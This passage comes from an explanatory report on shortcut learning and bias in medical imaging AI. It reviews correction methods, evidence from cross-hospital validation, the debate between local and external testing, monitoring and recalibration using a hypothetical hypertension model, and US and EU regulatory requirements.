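The team pretrained the network on two large public X-ray collections before training it on pneumonia. Pretraining on those collections alone didn't work as well, perhaps because their patients were less ill. Retraining more of the network on the skewed data also made the results worse. A developer can use this method without knowing how the heart-failure data are skewed, as long as there is a related task without the same skew.

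Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used a small, clean dataset for the same diagnosis. They trained a "teacher" network on it, then trained a "student" network on the larger, biased dataset. The student minimised its usual loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher:

total loss = log loss + sum over layers of the difference between student and teacher predictions

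Small classifiers attached to the inner layers supplied these predictions. The inner layers mattered because some shortcuts appeared early in the network. Networks trained on images with added noise became overconfident in the first layers, while those trained on images with an added square became overconfident in later layers. Matching only the final predictions was much less effective.

The team planted artificial shortcuts in chest X-rays and skin images and compared sensitivity for patients who fitted the pattern and patients who didn't. In one X-ray experiment, a small square in a fixed position matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. The difference in sensitivity was 91 points with ordinary training and 98 with Group DRO, but only 9 with distillation. When the shortcut was noise instead of a square, distillation still left a difference of 37 points, compared with 94 for ordinary training.

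The student networks also did well on X-rays from another hospital. When the noise had matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, their AUROC there was 0.733, compared with 0.461 for ordinary training and 0.737 for a network trained on clean images. Reweighting and Group DRO can't remove the shortcut in this case, because the training data contain no exceptions to give more weight to.

These comparisons give distillation an advantage, because only the student had help from a clean dataset and the researchers didn't tune the competing methods for their data. However, even a teacher trained on 56 skin images reduced the bias substantially.

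### Labelling a shortcut from a few examples

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of recording the attribute. An expert labels ten images from each combination of attribute and diagnosis. A pretrained network converts these images into lists of numbers, and the program averages the lists for each value of the attribute. The program then gives each remaining image the attribute value whose average is closest to the image's own list. The method worked well for medical devices on chest X-rays (AUROC 0.97) and less well for rulers in skin images (0.81).

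SpurCon then trains a small add-on network to give similar features to images with the same diagnosis. Pairs of images from the same patient that differ only in the shortcut get a weight of 4. For example, a patient's X-rays before and after a doctor inserts a chest tube can teach the network to ignore the tube. Pairs from the same patient that also share the shortcut get a weight of 2, and pairs that share only the diagnosis get a weight of 1.

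In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of attribute and diagnosis. The chest task was to detect a collapsed lung.

| Method | Chest, worst group | Chest, average | Skin, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier, reweighted | 71.0% | 80.0% | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |
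| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 71.1% | 51.0% | 91.4% | 0.872 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 58.6% | 69.3% | 26.9% | 61.2% | 0.858 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 65.0% | 80.3% | 0.848 |

SpurCon had the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but on the chest X-rays, reweighting a simple classifier achieved nearly all of the same improvement. Both methods used features from a network pretrained on medical images. Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting used a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which may partly explain their worse results.

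The simple classifier's score of zero on the skin images is weak evidence about whether it relied on rulers. Its accuracy was 98.2%, exactly the share of test images that showed benign lesions, so it apparently called nearly every lesion benign. Its AUROC was slightly higher than SpurCon's, and a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant might have fixed much of the problem.

### When a correction fails at another hospital

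In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections still work when a model is used outside the hospital where it was trained. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of label, patient attribute, training method, method setting and random start. The four labels were effusion, collapsed lung, enlarged heart and "no finding", and the four attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The six methods included ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and two forms of adversarial removal, and each was run with 12 settings and three random starts for each setting.

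For each disease, the researchers measured how much the share of sick patients the model missed differed between groups. For "no finding", they compared how often the model wrongly called ill patients healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose features revealed more about an attribute such as age tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases the researchers highlight.

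The corrections worked at the Boston hospital. In models detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

The team then tested the networks on five other X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was at least 0.5 in only eight of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and it was negative in five.

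One reason is that moving a model to another hospital can affect groups differently. In another test, a network trained at Stanford to recognise "no finding" had almost no gap between the sexes there. On the Boston images, it wrongly called ill women healthy 3.9 points more often than on the Stanford images, compared with an increase of 0.8 points for men.

Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, adversarial removal had the smallest average gap. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the attribute also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This makes sense because a network without information about the attribute can't misuse it, even if the link between attribute and disease changes.

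The advantage may be small. Yang and colleagues report very low p-values, one of them about 10⁻¹¹⁷, but calculated them from 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 results. A p-value calculated this way can be tiny even when the difference is small. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes the adversarial networks as only "slightly" fairer than those trained to improve the worst group.

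This result and the February 2026 benchmark, where adversarial removal did worse than rebalancing on chest X-rays, come from different kinds of tests, so they do not necessarily conflict. The benchmark reversed one strong, planted link, while Yang and colleagues measured gaps in data with many natural differences between hospitals.

### Losing real medical information

Removing an attribute can also remove genuine signs of disease. At the invented hospital, the model that uses only true diet ignores hair colour, but strict adversarial removal would still penalise it for using diet, because diet is correlated with hair colour. The only way to make this model's predictions independent of hair colour is to give every patient the same probability, which would lower its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.5.

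Yang and colleagues found that, for the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in how accurate their probabilities were. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.85, depending on the attribute. Part of this conflict is unavoidable. If a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally can't have both accurate probabilities in each group and equal error rates. A method can also narrow a gap by making predictions worse for the group that had better ones, which is known as levelling down.

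Yang and colleagues suggest that when an attribute really affects the disease, the model's reliance on it should match the size of that effect. This is a sensible aim, but hospital records seldom show how large the effect is. The researchers note that race may be linked to disease through social and economic conditions, which vary between places and over time. They leave it to whoever deploys the model to decide whether to use race as a stand-in for those conditions.

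### Shortcuts nobody has named

Reweighting, worst-group optimisation, adversarial removal and disentanglement all require developers to name the attribute first. Just Train Twice is designed to avoid this. It trains a model, gives more weight to the training patients the model gets wrong, and trains again. If the model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should include many patients who don't fit the pattern.

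This works better when the input almost determines the answer, as a photograph of a bird does, than when the outcome is uncertain. At the invented hospital, the model that uses true diet has no shortcut but is still wrong about 300 of 1,000 patients: 200 who eat salty food and don't have hypertension, and 100 who have hypertension but don't eat salty food. If the developer counted each of these patients three times, the apparent rate of hypertension would be 33% among people on a salty diet and 43% among everyone else, so the second model would learn that salt protects against high blood pressure.

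Transfer from a related task and distillation from a teacher don't require a label for the shortcut, so they could in principle remove one that nobody has noticed. But they work only if the cleaner task or dataset is free of the shortcut, which is hard to check when the shortcut is unknown. Boland and colleagues tested teachers whose data were not completely clean. When noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs, and in none of its healthy images, the student performed noticeably worse. A square that moved around the image did little harm even at 15%. The team therefore advises developers with limited time to start by removing the most recognisable cues, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

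## Deciding whether a model is ready for a given hospital

After developers have removed every shortcut they can find, each hospital still has to decide whether the model is safe for its own patients. Researchers disagree about what evidence this takes. Some want a model to succeed at outside hospitals before release. Others think a model doesn't need to work everywhere, and that each hospital should test it on its own patients and keep testing it.

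### External tests or local ones

*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, describes external testing as "a primary safety requirement" when the stakes are high, because a test at one hospital can miss shortcuts. It also calls for results from each hospital, not only a pooled average. Kelly and colleagues also wanted external tests and cited a review in which only 6% of 516 imaging studies had done one. But they expected complex tasks, such as predictions from health records, to also need some training at each site.

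In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue against demanding that every model work everywhere. In their hypothetical example, hospital A builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and it helps staff prevent outbreaks. A partner hospital, B, adopts the model and gets poor results, because A has a programme to control antibiotic use and B doesn't. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to stop using the model. They think demanding universal rules often produces systems that are mediocre at many hospitals instead of good at one.

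Futoma and colleagues require that a model work on later patients at the same hospital, and they say staff should ask whether it is right for the right reasons. If hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, the hospital would have to update the model. They also accept that one model may work in many places for some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation", which means testing a model at each hospital before use and regularly afterwards. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model is for. Many models also use facts about how a hospital delivers care, which the team calls operational inputs. The team would want an explanation if a model for predicting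 readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The shorter published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that staff at different hospitals may respond differently to the same recommendation, which only a local test can measure.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call for more external tests but argue that no number of them can fully validate a model. One of their examples is a model that predicts death from covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, but in a new group it could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could fall between 0.23 and 1.89, so the model might predict about four times the true number of deaths at one hospital and about half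 the true number at another. Because a single external test could give any result in these ranges, Van Calster and colleagues question journals that require "an external validation", which researchers may meet by reporting one favourable result.

Newer work suggests that a model's test results depend on who the patients are. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that models gave more accurate probabilities when their training patients resembled the target patients. For patients who had surgery alone, the rank correlation between the dissimilarity of the two groups and the model's error was about 0.8. In intensive care, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex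 ones trained elsewhere.

Youssef and colleagues still seem to go too far in suggesting that external tests may not be necessary. If a shortcut runs through all of a hospital's records, a model that relies on it will pass every local test until something changes, and by then doctors may be relying on the model. A test at a different kind of hospital can reveal the problem earlier. A failure there needn't stop the first hospital from using the model, but staff will then know that the model depends on something local.

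*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes a sensible compromise, which is to match the evidence to the intended use. A model for one hospital needs a test on that hospital's later patients, and a model for many hospitals also needs external tests. But participants in a 2024 research meeting, summarised in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), noted that testing long-term predictions can take years, during which patients go without a model that might help them.

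### When a stable local pattern changes

By Futoma and colleagues' reasoning, the invented hospital could keep the model that uses hair colour and the diet questionnaire, since it is more accurate there than the questionnaire alone. Three changes could upset it:

- **Families move.** The share of people on a salty diet who have dark hair falls from 80% to 65%, and the share among everyone else rises from 20% to 35%.
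- **Diets change.** Half of the people who eat salty food give it up, whatever their hair colour, and their risk of hypertension falls from 60% to 20%.
- **The catchment grows.** The hospital takes on 1,000 patients from a district like the third hospital's, where fair-haired families are the ones who eat salty food.

The model keeps giving the probabilities in the first row, while the actual rates change:

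| | Dark hair, "salty" | Fair hair, "salty" | All patients, predicted | All patients, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.6% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Families move | 55.3% | 47.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Diets change | 49.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 30.0% |
| Catchment grows | 52.0% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The model still works fairly well when families move. Its probabilities are off, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags the right groups. When diets change, it overestimates the risk for everyone. Leaving out hair colour would not have prevented this, because the questionnaire-only model would give everyone who answers "salty" a risk of 52% when the true rate had fallen to 43%.

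The model fails most seriously with the larger catchment. Fair-haired patients who answer "salty" now have a risk above the threshold, but the model flags none of them. Its average prediction still equals the overall rate, so a hospital that compared only those two numbers would miss the problem.

A hospital can therefore use a local pattern safely only if it would notice when the pattern changed. Here hair colour adds 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, but few hospitals would record it, so the gain hardly seems worth the extra monitoring. Hospital A's antibiotic programme better supports the argument for using local patterns, because staff know the model depends on the programme and would know if it ended.

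### Models that lost performance in use

The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic, a large American health-record software company, sold as a single model for all hospitals. According to Youssef and colleagues, the company reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 using data from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced it would tune a new version to each hospital's patients.

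Nobody has shown that a shortcut caused this drop. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to the training labels, which were based on billing codes assigned afterwards, not on clinical signs of when sepsis began. A model trained on such labels could well have learned billing or treatment habits, but this is unconfirmed.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUROC did not steadily decline. The likely causes are better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare, along with changes in which patients had operations.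 There is no evidence of a shortcut.

Evidence of shortcuts is stronger for some research models than for these deployed ones. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC was 0.67. When they also matched them on details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

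Recalls also provide little information about shortcuts. A study described in AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* found 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without clinical validation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, which can have many sources.

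### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its predictions from the people treating them. Youssef and colleagues suggest first testing the model on the hospital's past records, then running it silently and using the new data to adjust it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds checks for bias in subgroups and tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

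At the hypothetical hospital, staff would run the model on every new patient and store each predicted probability with its inputs and the model version. They would also need to measure the blood pressure of all these patients, or of a random sample, because doctors' diagnoses would miss some cases.

In a silent trial, doctors don't see the model's predictions, so the predictions can't change the outcomes used to judge the model. This also means the trial can't show whether doctors would act sensibly on the predictions. Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in how hospitals conduct them and what they measure.

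### How many patients a subgroup needs

Suppose another hospital, where only 5% of patients have fair hair, wants to know the model's sensitivity for that group. The number of fair-haired patients with hypertension it needs to test is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *d*²

where *S* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the value for a 95% confidence interval. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of 65% and accepts a margin of 10 percentage points either way, it needs

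1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² = 87.4, or 88 patients

If 28% of fair-haired patients have hypertension, the hospital must test 315 fair-haired patients to find 88 with the condition. To reach that many, it must include about 6,300 patients in all.

| Margin of error | Fair-haired patients with hypertension | All fair-haired patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 88 | 315 | 6,300 |
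| 5 points | 350 | 1,250 | 25,000 |

At 50 patients a day, the first test would take about four months and the second more than 16 months. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 52% of the dark-haired patients had hypertension, a test of 400 people would satisfy that rule. But it would include only about six fair-haired patients with hypertension, so the margin of error for the model's sensitivity in that group would be almost 40 percentage points either way.

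A hospital that can't wait could recruit more patients from the small group, add past records, or combine its results with those of similar hospitals. Combining results helps only if the model behaves similarly at those hospitals, which is partly what the test is meant to find out.

### Recalibration

If the probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate the model without retraining it. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local data:

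ln(new odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(old odds)

The first number moves all the predictions up or down, and the second makes them more or less extreme. By the end of the EuroSCORE study, for example, the odds of death were about 0.35 times what the model predicted. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 0.35 would reduce a risk of 20% to about 8%.

Recalibration can't repair the hair-colour model after the catchment grows. The model gives a risk of 40% both to fair-haired patients who answer "salty" and to dark-haired patients who answer "not salty", but the true rates are now 52% and 28%. Any formula that uses only the old probability will give both groups the same new probability. The hospital would have to retrain the model or remove hair colour from its inputs.

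Recalibration also did little for a real model that predicted blood pressure, described in *When Validation Fails* (2025). The model's R² on intensive care patients from other hospitals was −0.170, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. Recalibration raised this only to 0.024, and reweighting the data to match the new patients left it at −0.141. The researchers attribute the poor results to differences in patients, in the distributions of the model's inputs and in how hospitals took measurements.

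### When to stop, and what to watch

Before it sees the results, a hospital should decide which results would stop it from using the model. Van Calster and colleagues warn that common success criteria, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, have no scientific basis. A rule based on harm is more useful. For example, the invented hospital might refuse to start using the model if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was below 50% in any group it had named beforehand.

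It could also pause the model if the number of patients with hypertension in a month differed from the predicted number by more than 22. With 500 patients a month, this would happen by chance about once in 30 months. If diets changed as above, the model would predict about 187 cases and there would be about 150, so the rule would probably pause the model within the first month.

The same rule would miss the change in catchment, even if the hospital checked the new district separately, because the average prediction is correct there too. The hospital could detect the change by checking the patients the model flags, since only 40% of those in the new district would have hypertension, compared with the 57.6% the model predicts. Monitoring the AUROC alone isn't enough either. Van Calster and colleagues report that models for kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals kept an AUROC of about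 0.75 for nine years while increasingly overestimating the risk.

Monitoring becomes harder once doctors see the predictions, because successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. It also takes staff time, and NHS staff interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted that every site could sustain the work. They suggested that local specialists or a central body might do it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models.

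### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. As of December 2026, its main guidance on such devices is still a draft from January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft as covering a product's whole life. *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that FDA expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift after release. These are recommendations, and most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require prospective testing on people. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has made finalising the draft a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October.

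The National Law Review reports that in August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned updates in advance. Such a plan could in principle cover tuning a model to each hospital's patients.

Some software is exempt from these rules. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some tools that support a clinician's decision, as long as the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed enforcement for some tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. A hypertension score based on a table of records might therefore not need FDA review, while an X-ray model would.

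FDA also published a discussion paper in August 2026 on how to regulate generative AI. The paper creates no requirements, but it includes silent ("shadow") deployment among the possible forms of clinical evidence, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act addresses local data more directly. Article 10 requires a high-risk system's data to reflect the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical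 devices.

Meeting this requirement wouldn't rule out a shortcut, since records from throughout the salty-diet region would still link hair colour to hypertension.

### What is public about authorised devices

Hospitals often can't tell from public documents where a manufacturer tested its device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 127 (18.4%) reported study sites, with a median of four, and 31 (4.5%) reported patients' demographics. An earlier survey, in Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022), found no public information on whether 93 of 130 devices were tested at several sites. Manufacturers may have tested at more sites than they disclosed.

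Counting sites by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of the counting. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, an automated system's site count matched that of human readers for 82% of those 130 devices.

In the newest survey, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, looking at clinical trials instead of test sites. According to epocrates, they propose that the FDA require representative tests on past data before clearance, studies in working hospitals around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes at several centres afterwards.

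Even less information is available about where training patients come from. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined 56 studies that identified the location of their American patients. Of these, 40 used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients. The figures cover published research, so the training data for authorised devices may be either more or less varied.
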